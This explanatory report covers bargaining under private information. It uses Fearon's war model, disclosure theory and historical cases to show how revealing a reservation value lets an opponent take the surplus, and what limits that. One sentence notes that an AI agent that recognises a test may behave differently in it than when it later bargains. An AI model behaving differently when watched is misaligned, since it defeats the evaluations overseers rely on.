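# How full disclosure of reservation values invites exploitation in bargaining

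## Reservation values, private information and costly conflict

A reservation value, also called a limit or walk-away point, is the worst deal a party to a negotiation would accept rather than walk away. Most negotiators keep theirs secret. An opponent who learns a party's limit can offer just enough to keep that party at the table and take everything else. An opponent who also knows how the party makes decisions, or where it is weak, may find threats it will give in to or attacks it cannot fend off. But parties who do not know each other's limits sometimes miss deals that both would have liked, which does serious harm when the alternative is a fight. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off for decades. It now also comes up in research on AI agents, since software might be able to reveal its limits far more fully than a human negotiator can.

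The seller of a used car might rather keep it than accept less than $6,000, and the buyer might rather look elsewhere than pay more than $8,000. These two figures are their reservation values. Any price between them leaves both better off than no sale, and these prices make up the bargaining range. The surplus is their combined gain from the sale, here $2,000. The price determines how they split the surplus but not its size. At $6,500, the buyer gains $1,500 and the seller gains $500.

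Now suppose that neither knows the other's figure. The seller guesses that the buyer would pay up to $9,000 and holds out for $8,500, so the buyer leaves. They lose the surplus even though both acted reasonably given what they knew. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that a bargainer who is unsure about the other side has to weigh a more favourable demand against the risk of refusal, and some of those gambles fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, unless a sale is certain from the start to benefit both sides, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale in every case where both would benefit without an outside subsidy.

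### Why rational parties fight

War raises the same problem with higher stakes. Fighting harms both sides, so both would be better off if they agreed beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from doing so.

His simplest example has two states dividing $100. Each can instead pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if State A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B (as fractions of the prize), both sides will accept any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, so an acceptable deal always exists if war is costly.

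The result assumes that there is a single true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize. Fearon considers none of these assumptions especially strong. He notes that states can make a prize easier to divide by adding cash or linking it to another issue, though he grants that no one in 1870 would have proposed that two princes alternate on the Spanish throne.

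The usual explanation for an unnecessary war is that somebody miscalculated. Fearon accepts this explanation but finds it incomplete. If both states in the example felt sure of victory, each would hold out for $80 of the $100 and no split could satisfy them. But two rational leaders with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. Miscalculation therefore doesn't explain why the better-informed side does not just tell the other, since both would gain from clearing up the disagreement.

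A state's claim that it is willing to fight is hard to believe, because a state that would back down gains by sounding just as determined. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had discounted such talk, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Fearon proves a formal version of this point by adding an opening announcement to a bargaining game in which one state makes a demand and the other accepts or fights. Provided the first state does not randomise among demands, it makes the same demand whatever the other announces, and the risk of war does not change. An announcement carries information only when it imposes a burden that a less determined state would be unwilling to accept. Mobilising troops can do that, but it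 may also make war more likely.

The same obstacle applies to information about strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Merely announcing this would not have convinced Russian leaders, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

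Fearon is candid about how far the history supports him. He knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness as a sign that they themselves were militarily weaker than they had thought, whereas leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. Private information about willingness to fight therefore stands on firmer ground than private information about strength. (His other main explanation is the commitment problem: two sides may know everything about each other and still fight, because nothing would stop one of them from breaking a peaceful deal later.)

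### A crisis in numbers

The following example uses the structure of Fearon's model with numbers chosen for this report. Two states divide a prize worth 1, and each would win a war with probability 0.5. War would cost State 1 0.1, which both states know. It would cost State 2 an amount c that only State 2 knows. State 1 knows only that c is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4. Game theorists call such private information a player's type, and State 2 is a tough type if c is low. State 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share x, and State 2 either accepts the remaining 1 − x or fights.

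War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to State 1 and 0.5 − c to State 2, and these are their reservation values. The bargaining range for State 1's share is therefore 0.4 to 0.5 + c, and the surplus from peace is 0.1 + c. For every value of c, an even split lies inside this range or, for the toughest type, at its edge. State 1 could therefore guarantee peace by demanding 0.5.

It does better, on average, by asking for more. State 2 fights when war is worth more to it than the offer, that is, when 0.5 − c > 1 − x, or c < x − 0.5. For demands between 0.5 and 0.9 the chance of this is (x − 0.5)/0.4. State 1 gets 0.4 if there is a war and x if there is not, so its average payoff is

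(x − 0.5)/0.4 × 0.4 + (0.9 − x)/0.4 × x = 3.25x − 2.5x² − 0.5.

This expression peaks where 3.25 − 5x = 0, at x = 0.65.

| State 1's demand | Chance of war | State 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.400 |

At a demand of 0.65, State 1's expected gain from asking for slightly more equals its expected loss. If it raises the demand by 0.01, State 2 still accepts about 62.5% of the time, so State 1 gains about 0.00625 on average. The increase also makes war 2.5 percentage points more likely, and State 1 loses 0.25 (the difference between 0.65 and 0.4) in each additional war, for an average loss of 0.00625.

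State 1 demands 0.65, and every type of State 2 with c below 0.15 fights, so war breaks out with probability 0.375. State 1 receives 0.556 on average. State 2 receives 0.378 on average, with 0.35 going to each type that accepts and an average of 0.425 to those that fight. Together the two states receive 0.934 of a prize worth 1. War destroys the other 0.066 on average, which is the probability of war (0.375) times the average combined cost of a war (0.175).

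State 1 knows that all of this waste is avoidable. Demanding 0.60 instead would cut the risk of war by a third and lower State 1's average payoff by only 0.006, but State 1 has no reason of its own to accept even that small loss. In this example, it would make a demand that carries no risk of war only if its own cost of war were 0.4 or more. Fearon proves more generally that whenever the demanding side's own costs are small enough, its best demand carries some risk of war. This problem is milder than the one Myerson and Satterthwaite found, because everyone knows in advance that a deal would benefit both sides, and a rule imposing an even split would end the risk of war. War happens because the side with the final offer tries to get more than an even split.

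Under secrecy, the toughest types of State 2 go to war and get exactly their reservation value, while weaker types get more than theirs. A State 2 with c = 0.4 would have settled for 0.1 but receives 0.35. The extra 0.25 is its information rent, the part of the surplus that a party keeps only because the other side does not know its limit. With c = 0.2, the limit is 0.3 and the rent is 0.05. In general, an accepting type earns a rent of c − 0.15, which averages 0.125 across accepting types. It earns this rent because State 1 cannot tell it apart from tougher types and sets one demand for all of them. If State 1 could see c, it would demand 0.5 + c and the rent would vanish.

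An announcement would not help State 1 learn c. If claiming low costs led to a smaller demand, every type would claim to have no costs, and State 1 would be right to ignore such claims.

### Showing a limit instead of announcing it

Verifiable disclosure means revealing information in a form that cannot be false, although it may be incomplete. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, define it by letting a player name a set of possible types that must include its true type. A State 2 with c = 0.3 could prove that c is 0.3, that c lies between 0.2 and 0.4, or nothing at all, but it could not prove that c is 0. Fearon's argument depends on unverified claims not being credible. Verifiable disclosure removes that obstacle, though a state that can prove its limit may still prefer not to reveal it.

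People have few ways of proving such things about themselves. They rely instead on tone of voice, body language and facial expression, and on contracts, treaties and audits when more is at stake (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). An AI agent is a program, and programs can be inspected. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, point out that one can run many copies of an AI, erase its memory or read its source code. Anyone who has the code can also simulate the agent to learn what it will do, which is the premise of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). Simulation might be enough to reveal a reservation value. An inspector could present fresh copies of State 2's negotiating agent with demands of 0.55, then 0.60, then 0.65, and note where the copies stop accepting and start to fight, without needing to understand why the limit is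 there.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* opens with Fearon's taxonomy and considers a similar procedure for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broad human-level abilities or better. An AGI could give the other side copies of itself to examine until that side was satisfied. Greater intelligence alone would not have the same effect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* stresses that bargaining under private information fails because of the parties' incentives, so more capable agents could fail in the same way.

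How close existing systems come to this depends on what they are reading. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the telltale class names removed, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models have improved a great deal since then. But people wrote these strategies in Python, and the weights of a neural network are far harder to read. Levine notes that even the engineers who design today's AI systems can often follow their reasoning only through the text the systems write while working.

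Full mutual transparency is therefore still mostly a theoretical assumption. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call it a strong one, since in most practical settings an agent can at best question another without seeing its internal workings. The answers may not show how the other agent will bargain, because the system tested may not be the one that later bargains, and an agent that recognises a test can behave differently in it. Kovarik and colleagues concede that it can be problematic to assume, as they do, that a simulation is indistinguishable from reality. According to Clifton, a very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that only resource-intensive simulations of many hypothetical situations could reveal it.

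## How a known reservation value can cost an agent its whole gain

If State 1 learns c before making its demand, it demands 0.5 + c and leaves State 2 exactly its war payoff. State 2 has nothing to gain by fighting, so it accepts, and there is no war for any value of c. (If State 2 might fight when the two payoffs are equal, State 1 can demand slightly less.) Since c averages 0.2, State 1 now receives 0.7 on average and State 2 receives 0.3.

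Under secrecy, State 1 averaged 0.556 and State 2 averaged 0.378. State 1 therefore gains 0.144 from disclosure. Of this, 0.066 is value that wars used to destroy and 0.078 is information rent that State 2 used to keep. Only the weaker types of State 2 lose. A State 2 with c = 0.3 drops from 0.35 to 0.2, while one with c = 0.1 used to get an average of 0.4 by fighting and now receives 0.4 in peace. No type gains, so State 2 gets no part of the gain from ending war, even if its own disclosure made that gain possible.

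The same thing happens in ordinary markets. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, consider a buyer who can prove what a good is worth to her before a seller names a final price. If she proves the exact figure, the seller charges it and she gains nothing from the purchase. An insurer who knows a customer's risk can likewise write a contract that is barely worth signing. In their third case, which involves no money, a proposer wants some policy set as high as possible, while a second party prefers the level θ and can veto any change from the current level of 0. The second party likes 2θ exactly as much as 0, so a proposer who knows θ proposes 2θ.

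In the model, State 1 takes the whole surplus because it knows c exactly and can make a final offer, and because State 2 accepts anything better than fighting and has nobody else to bargain with. Many real negotiations lack at least one of these conditions, and some of the conditions matter much more than others.

### Knowing the limit only roughly

Exact knowledge of c matters least, because a decent estimate lets State 1 take most of what it could take with the exact figure. Suppose State 1 knows only that c lies between 0.25 and 0.35, with every value equally likely. Its best demand is 0.75, which every type in that range accepts. Asking for 0.76 would gain it at most 0.01 and carry a 10% chance of a war that would leave it 0.35 worse off. A State 2 with c = 0.3 therefore receives 0.25 and keeps only 0.05 of a surplus of 0.4.

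A confident mistake mainly hurts the side that makes it. If State 1 wrongly believes that c is 0.32, it demands 0.82 and State 2 fights. State 2 gets 0.2, the same as if State 1 had known the true c, but State 1 gets 0.4 instead of 0.8.

### Whether the offer is really final

The final offer matters far more. If State 2 has c = 0.3, war is worth 0.4 to State 1 and 0.2 to State 2. Suppose State 1 demands 0.8 and says this is its final offer. State 2 replies that it wants 0.4, which would leave State 1 with 0.6. If State 1 can still accept, it will take the 0.6 over a war worth 0.4. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about such ultimatums. An opponent can dismiss a "final" offer as bluster unless the party making it would want to carry out its threat after a refusal.

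If neither side can impose an end to the bargaining, theorists have two standard ways of predicting the deal. One, proposed by John Nash in 1950, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. An even split of the surplus gives gains of 0.2 each and a product of 0.04. Gains of 0.3 and 0.1 give a product of only 0.03, and a deal that gives one side the whole surplus gives a product of zero. State 2 therefore gets its war payoff of 0.2 plus half the surplus, or 0.4. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions: it wastes none of the surplus, it treats parties in identical positions alike, its answer doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction, and its answer doesn't change when options that nobody would have chosen are removed.

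Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the haggling itself. The parties take turns proposing a split, and neither gets any of the prize until they agree. Each refusal delays agreement by a round, which multiplies the value of any later deal by a factor δ just below 1. A proposer offers the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and proposing in the next round. If the proposer keeps u, the other side's share of 1 − u must equal δu, so u = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the split is 0.526 to 0.474, and with δ = 0.99 it is 0.5025 to 0.4975. As the time between offers shrinks, equally patient parties approach an even split. A party that loses value from delay twice as fast as the other ends up with about a third of the prize.

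War enters this model as an option to walk out after refusing an offer. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed that this option changes the deal only if walking out is worth more to a party than what it would get by staying. This is the outside-option principle. Both states can expect about 0.5 from bargaining, so State 1 would not fight for 0.4, nor State 2 for 0.2. State 2 therefore gets about 0.5, even though State 1 knows that it would have settled for 0.2. If war were worth 0.6 to State 1, its threat to fight would be credible and State 2 would get 0.4. In their laboratory test, *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), the principle predicted deals well in comparison with the common practice of treating outside options as the no-deal payoffs in Nash's formula.

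The table gives State 2's payoff under each set of rules.

| State 2's cost of war (c) | c secret, final offer | c known, final offer | c known, Nash's solution | c known, alternating offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 (war) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 (war) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

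State 1 has the same information in each of the last three columns, but the payoff of a State 2 with c = 0.3 ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. Each extra 0.1 of known cost lowers State 2's payoff by 0.1 under a final offer, by 0.05 under Nash's solution, and not at all under alternating offers.

How a war would start determines which of the last two columns applies. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain, alternating offers lead to Nash's solution if every refusal carries a small risk that some outside event will end the talks. If a stray shot could start the war while the two states bargain, State 2's weakness in war reduces its share to 0.4. If war begins only when one side chooses it, State 2 gets about 0.5.

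The right to reply doesn't always protect the weaker side, though. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, study crises in which one state is content with the status quo and the other would rather fight than live with it. They start with Robert Powell's earlier model, in which both states make offers but each can go to war only in a round when the other has made an offer. The contented state still takes the whole surplus. Leventoğlu and Tarar then let either state attack in any round, which gives both some leverage. If the states are very patient, almost any split in the bargaining range can result, but if they are impatient, whoever proposes first takes the whole surplus, much as if it had made a final offer, because neither will wait for a better deal.

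Some parties can also make their ultimatums believable. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, Ozyurt (2015) models negotiators who may pass for stubborn types that always carry out their threats, and finds that bargaining power shifts towards the side that can influence the deadline. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. An AI system acting for State 1 might then prove that it would fight after any refusal and so push State 2 back down to 0.2. Schelling's doubts about final offers may apply less to such systems than to people.

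### Having someone else to deal with

In the used-car example, a buyer who reveals that she would pay up to $8,000 can expect a final price of $8,000. But if another dealer sells an equivalent car for $7,000, the most she will pay this seller is $7,000, so she keeps at least $1,000 of value. Revealing how much the car is worth to her then does little harm, as long as the seller also knows about the other dealer.

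In bargaining, a second possible partner helps only if it offers a good enough deal. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea analyse a seller facing two buyers, one who values a good at h and one who values it at a lower amount, l. Under the principle, if the players are patient, the price approaches the larger of h/2 and l. Suppose the good is worth nothing to the seller and $8,000 to one buyer. The price is then about $4,000 if the other buyer would pay $3,000, but about $5,000 if the other would pay $5,000. Abreu and Manea add that other outcomes are possible, with prices as high as h. In all of them the seller does well even though its reservation value of zero is known. State 2 lacks the protection of a second partner because it cannot settle its dispute with anyone else.

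### Refusing offers that beat no deal

State 2 might also turn down an offer that is better than war. Experimenters have studied this kind of refusal for decades in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of, say, $10 and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The proposer knows that the responder's reservation value in money is zero, because refusing leaves the responder with nothing. The offer is final, and there is nobody else to deal with. If responders accepted anything better than nothing, proposers could offer $1 and keep $9.

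Most proposers offer far more. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference article on decision theory, describes an experiment with $10 in which responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. Against these responders, a proposer who offers $5 earns $4.80 on average, while one who offers $1 earns $1.80.

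Responders may find an insulting offer worse than no money. Their true limit would then be above zero, but a proposer who knew it could still push them down to it, so the extraction argument would survive. However, a simple dislike of unequal outcomes does not explain the results of an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in which responders were much more willing to accept $2 when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. The outcome was just as unequal, so they seem to have been reacting to the proposer's choice.

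However, many people accept very little. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites recent data in which 81% of subjects accepted splits as unequal as 85–15. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that rejections become rarer as the sum grows, so a state or company with a lot at stake probably shouldn't count on being indignant enough to reject a low offer.

Language models are less predictable. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that they reject low offers unless told to act as pure maximisers, though this varies by model and prompt. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) gave twelve fairly small models a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In one version, a model that refused was guaranteed 40 points, so every model's threshold for accepting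 should have been 40. Only the one model trained specifically for reasoning set its threshold there. Another accepted every offer, including 10 points. In the ordinary version, where a model that refused got nothing, two models rejected almost every offer. An opponent who knew only what these models would get without a deal could not have predicted what they would accept. Much stronger models now exist and may follow their incentives more closely.

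### Accepting unfair offers only some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, imagines agents that can read each other's source code. If an agent accepts any deal that is better than no deal, the others will offer it only the worst such deal. But if it always refuses anything below its idea of a fair share, it gets nothing from a partner whose idea of fairness differs slightly. Yudkowsky proposes that an agent accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would have from the fair deal.

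When there is only one final offer, an agent can follow this rule by refusing at random. Suppose the fair deal between State 1 and a State 2 with c = 0.3 gives each a gain of 0.2 over war. State 1 instead demands 0.7, which would give it a gain of 0.3 and State 2 a gain of 0.1. State 2 accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time. State 1's average gain is then just under 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, so it would have done better with the fair demand of 0.6. In general, State 2 accepts with a probability slightly below State 1's fair gain divided by the gain State 1 demands.

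| State 1's demand | State 2 accepts just under | State 1's average gain | State 2's average gain | Surplus lost to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (fair) | always accepts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

If State 1 knows the rule and shares State 2's view of what is fair, it demands 0.6 and the rule causes no loss. State 2 still gets half the surplus, even though its limit is public.

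The rule wastes value when State 1 demands more anyway, perhaps because it honestly believes that 0.7 is fair. War then breaks out at least a third of the time, and each war destroys 0.4. State 2 gains 0.07 on average, when it could have gained 0.1 by accepting. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which presents the rule as a fictional lesson for children, stresses that the rule is meant to remove the incentive for unfair offers rather than to retaliate, since a bad offer may be an honest mistake. Some waste may be unavoidable, because according to *Ultimatum Game*, Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give agents no reason to lie about what they want.

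It is also unclear whether a rational agent would stick to the rule. Once State 1 has demanded 0.7, State 2 is better off accepting. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent compares only the consequences of its current options, so State 2 should accept. Yudkowsky relies on logical decision theory, under which an agent also considers how others' predictions of its response affect their offers. That argument is convincing only if the proposer can predict the response. If State 1 cannot read or guess State 2's rule, State 2's refusals do not lead State 1 to demand less, and State 2 fights wars it could have avoided.

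A proposer may also mistake a firm responder for a soft one. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, most responders accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. A few softer responders accept it with 90% probability. If more than one responder in fourteen is soft, a proposer who cannot tell them apart earns more on average by offering everyone $3 than by splitting evenly. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule therefore has a reason to reveal its decision procedure, even though it gains nothing by revealing its limit.

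### Revealing a commitment instead of a limit

A commitment to a minimum demand is a promise to fight rather than accept less, even if that means rejecting some deals that are better than war. Revealing such a commitment can have the opposite effect to revealing a limit. Suppose a State 2 with c = 0.3 publicly and irrevocably commits, before State 1 makes any demand, to fight unless it receives at least 0.59. State 1 can now get 0.41 in peace or 0.4 from war, so it demands 0.41. State 2 receives 0.59 instead of 0.2, although its cost of war is public in both cases.

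Schelling saw bargaining largely as a contest to establish such commitments. The party that moves first, which game theorists call the leader, chooses which deals remain possible, and the other party picks the best of those left. In the ultimatum game, a responder that predictably rejects anything below $9 receives $9 from a proposer that makes the offer most profitable to itself.

The advantage depends on timing. If State 1 has already bound itself to demand 0.8 when State 2 commits to 0.59, the two demands add up to more than the prize and war follows. Nash studied a game in which both sides make binding demands at once. Any split in the bargaining range can be stable in that game, and so can some pairs of demands that end in disagreement. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which a party can back down from its commitment but does not know in advance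 how large the penalty will be. Deadlock can still happen, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make it less likely. Schelling stressed how hard it is to make such commitments binding.

An inspector who tests copies of State 2's negotiating agent will learn the lowest offer it will actually accept. If the agent has made no commitment, the copies accept 0.2, so State 1 offers 0.2. If the agent has already committed to a threshold of 0.59, the copies choose war over any lower offer. The inspector may also work out that war is worth only 0.2 to State 2, but State 1 can no longer use that knowledge to get a lower offer accepted.

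### One-sided and mutual disclosure

Knowing the other side's limit helps a party only if it has some power to act on it. In the crisis model, State 1's limit of 0.4 is public throughout, but State 2 gains nothing from knowing it because State 2 never makes an offer. If a coin toss decided which side made the final offer, a State 2 with c = 0.3 would get 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.4, the same as under Nash's solution.

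Where both sides have that power, a party that discloses alone is at a disadvantage. Suppose the car buyer proves that her limit is $8,000 and suggests splitting the surplus evenly. The seller, whose real limit is $6,000, claims that the car is worth $7,500 to him and proposes $7,750 as the fair price. She cannot check his claim. If he had to prove his limit too, an even split would put the price at $7,000. In its summary of the theory, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) similarly treats the even split as the natural benchmark when both limits are known, and says that a party that alone knows both can capture most of the surplus.

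Yudkowsky's rule has the same weakness, and he notes that an agent using it must consider what the other side would lose and what alternatives it has. Suppose State 2 believes that war is worth 0.4 to State 1 when it is really worth 0.5. State 2 then accepts a demand of 0.7 about two thirds of the time, expecting this to leave State 1 no better off than a demand of 0.6. State 1 instead averages about 0.63, so it gains from making the unfair demand because war hurts it less than State 2 thinks.

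## What happened when people's limits became known

Negotiators rarely prove their limits to each other by choice. Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from cases in which one side found out another way, such as when codebreakers read a government's telegrams, a court rule made a defendant hand over an insurance policy, or a website displayed a worker's past pay. In laboratory experiments, researchers can control what each side knows.

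### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the leading naval powers met in Washington to negotiate limits on their fleets. The United States and Britain wanted a 5:5:3 ratio for battleships and aircraft carriers, which would give Japan 60% of the strength of either. Japan wanted 5:5:3.5, or 70%. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, naval personnel on both sides thought the difference would affect, and might decide, whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

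During the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the Japanese government cabled its delegates the lowest ratio of warships they could accept. It did not know that Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. According to a U.S. Army account, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The American negotiators learned that Japan would accept a 5:5:3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan if pressed, so they held out for it and got it.

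The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits Yardley's bureau with this success. The U.S. Department of Defense history is more cautious. Japan might well have conceded anyway, since Britain and the United States both demanded 5:5:3 and were in a strong position to insist on it. The *New York Times* had also guessed Japan's limit without reading any telegrams. The telegrams probably mattered most by making it safer for the American negotiators to hold out. Without them, they would have faced the same kind of gamble as State 1 in the crisis model.

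Japan also kept a good deal of the surplus. It was the weakest of the three main naval powers and would have fallen much further behind in a building race. It scrapped far fewer ships than either of the others, and the treaty restricted new American and British bases in much of the western Pacific. The telegrams revealed the lowest ratio the delegates could accept, but Japan would probably still have preferred a somewhat lower ratio to no treaty. The Americans won the last concession Tokyo had authorised, which was worth much less to Japan than its total gain from the deal.

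Two later conferences show that such knowledge can be of little use. At Geneva in 1927, British codebreakers were reading the main American and Japanese codes, but the talks collapsed because Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States was willing to pay to match. At London in 1930, they seem to have read the messages of all the other delegations, but the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, cared more about winning American support for disarmament than about driving a hard bargain, and he had already accepted many American demands.

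### Insurance limits in malpractice suits

A patient who sues an American doctor can usually find out how much insurance the doctor has. Federal rules have let litigants obtain each other's liability policies since 1970, and since 1993 have required them to hand the policies over without being asked. Texas has a similar rule for its own courts. The 1970 rule's drafters argued that lawyers who knew the coverage could appraise a case realistically instead of guessing. They expected this to help some cases settle without a costly trial, but granted that it might have the opposite effect in others.

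Silver, Hyman and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money*, examined 12,383 claims closed with a payment in Texas between 1988 and 2005, leaving out the smallest cases. In 16% of them, the patient received between 95% and 100% of the policy limit, and most of these payments matched the limit exactly. The share was 32% for injuries to newborns, where damages tend to be large. It was 38% for policies of up to $250,000 and 4.2% for policies above $1 million. Payments above the limit were rare, and doctors paid out of pocket, apart from deductibles, in only 77 claims.

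Knowing the limit of a doctor's insurance policy can help a patient get all of it. Suppose a patient has an even chance of winning $2 million from a doctor with a $500,000 policy. If the insurer could never owe more than $500,000, it would expect to lose $250,000 at trial, plus legal fees, and would probably refuse to settle for $500,000. But under Texas law, an insurer that unreasonably rejects an offer to settle within the limit can be liable for the whole verdict. Rejecting a demand for $500,000 could then cost it $1 million on average. A lawyer who knows the limit can demand exactly $500,000, whereas one who guesses too high and demands $600,000 does not put the insurer under the same pressure.

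Some clustering would occur even without disclosure, because there is often no other money to collect. In Texas cases that reached a jury verdict, patients collected an average of 87% of verdicts below the limit but only 15% of the amounts above it. *Everything's Bigger in Texas* (Baker, Helland and Klick, 2015) points to an informal norm among claimants against pursuing a doctor's personal assets unless the doctor is grossly underinsured. Silver and colleagues think ordinary self-interest explains most of it. In their example, an insurer offers its full $500,000 and the doctor has another $250,000 that a court could seize. A patient who goes to trial for the full $750,000 gives up a certain $500,000, so going to trial is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above two thirds, even before legal costs.

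The figures also show that a patient cannot get money merely because an insurer is able to pay it. More than four fifths of payments were below 95% of the limit. If a patient has a $100,000 injury and the doctor has a $1 million policy, the insurer would rather go to trial than pay anything close to $1 million. Its reservation value is roughly what it expects to lose at trial, including legal fees, and the patient cannot learn that amount from the policy. The policy limit becomes the insurer's reservation value only when the claim is large enough.

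Disclosing a low limit can even help the doctor. Lawyers told Silver and colleagues that they routinely turn down cases in which the doctor has too little insurance. Some insurers reasoned the same way, and in 1985 one cut the largest policy it would sell in the Chicago area from $1 million to $200,000 to slow the growth of claims. A small policy is rather like State 2's commitment to a minimum share, because the doctor chooses it before the dispute and cannot increase it afterwards. The patient bears any part of the loss the policy does not cover.

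It is harder to tell whether disclosure prevents trials. Juries found for the patient in only 350 of the 15,065 cases in the researchers' wider Texas data, but the data omit most cases that the defence won at trial because nobody paid anything. They also include no comparison group in which limits stayed secret. Disclosing the policy removes one source of disagreement, but some cases still go to trial because the two sides can disagree about who was at fault or what a jury will award. Plaintiffs often misjudge how a trial will turn out. In the studies of litigation that Silver and colleagues review, between 56% and 65% of plaintiffs who rejected a final offer would have done better to accept it.

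### Past pay and job offers

A worker's past pay is only a signal of the lowest pay she would accept. She might take a pay cut to work closer to home, or refuse to move without a large raise. An employer may also take high past pay as evidence of skill, which makes it harder to test whether employers use past pay to bargain.

*How Do Employers Use Compensation History* (Barach and Horton, 2020) reports an experiment on an online platform where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Workers apply by naming an hourly wage, and employers can make a counteroffer. Over two weeks in 2014, the platform randomly chose which of 5,922 employers could see what each applicant had earned in earlier jobs on the platform.

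Most employers who hired someone paid the wage the worker had asked for. When the two sides did bargain, workers got 88% of their original request if employers could see their past pay and 96% if they could not. This is consistent with employers using past pay to judge how far a worker will come down. But the comparison rests on only 105 jobs in each group, and the difference is borderline statistically significant.

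Employers who could not see applicants' past pay also hired workers who had previously earned 13% less than those hired by other employers, so they paid lower wages on average even though they bargained less successfully. Barach and Horton therefore checked whether low-paid workers bargain better in general, and found no sign of it. The gain from secrecy was largest for workers with relatively low wages, as the crisis model would suggest, since only the weaker types in that model have an information rent to lose.

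Employers who could not see past pay filled 43% of their jobs, compared with 40% for employers who could, so hiding it did not lead to fewer deals. They also looked at about 7% more applicants and asked more questions. They seem to have spent more time on their own research to replace the missing information. When the platform made past pay visible again, they appear to have asked fewer questions. However, the workers did not know that their pay history might be hidden, and they might ask for different wages under a permanent ban.

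A second experiment measured what recruiters infer from past pay. Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023), in *Salary History and Employer Demand*, hired several hundred recruiters to assess more than 2,000 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters did not know that the job and the applicants were fictitious. The researchers varied whether applicants stated their current salary and how high it was, then asked recruiters what salary they would offer, the most they would pay, and what competing offers they thought the applicant could get.

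| For each extra $1 of disclosed salary | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Recruiter's estimate of the applicant's competing offers | $0.77 |
| Most the recruiter would be willing to pay | $0.65 |
| Salary the recruiter would offer | $0.68 |

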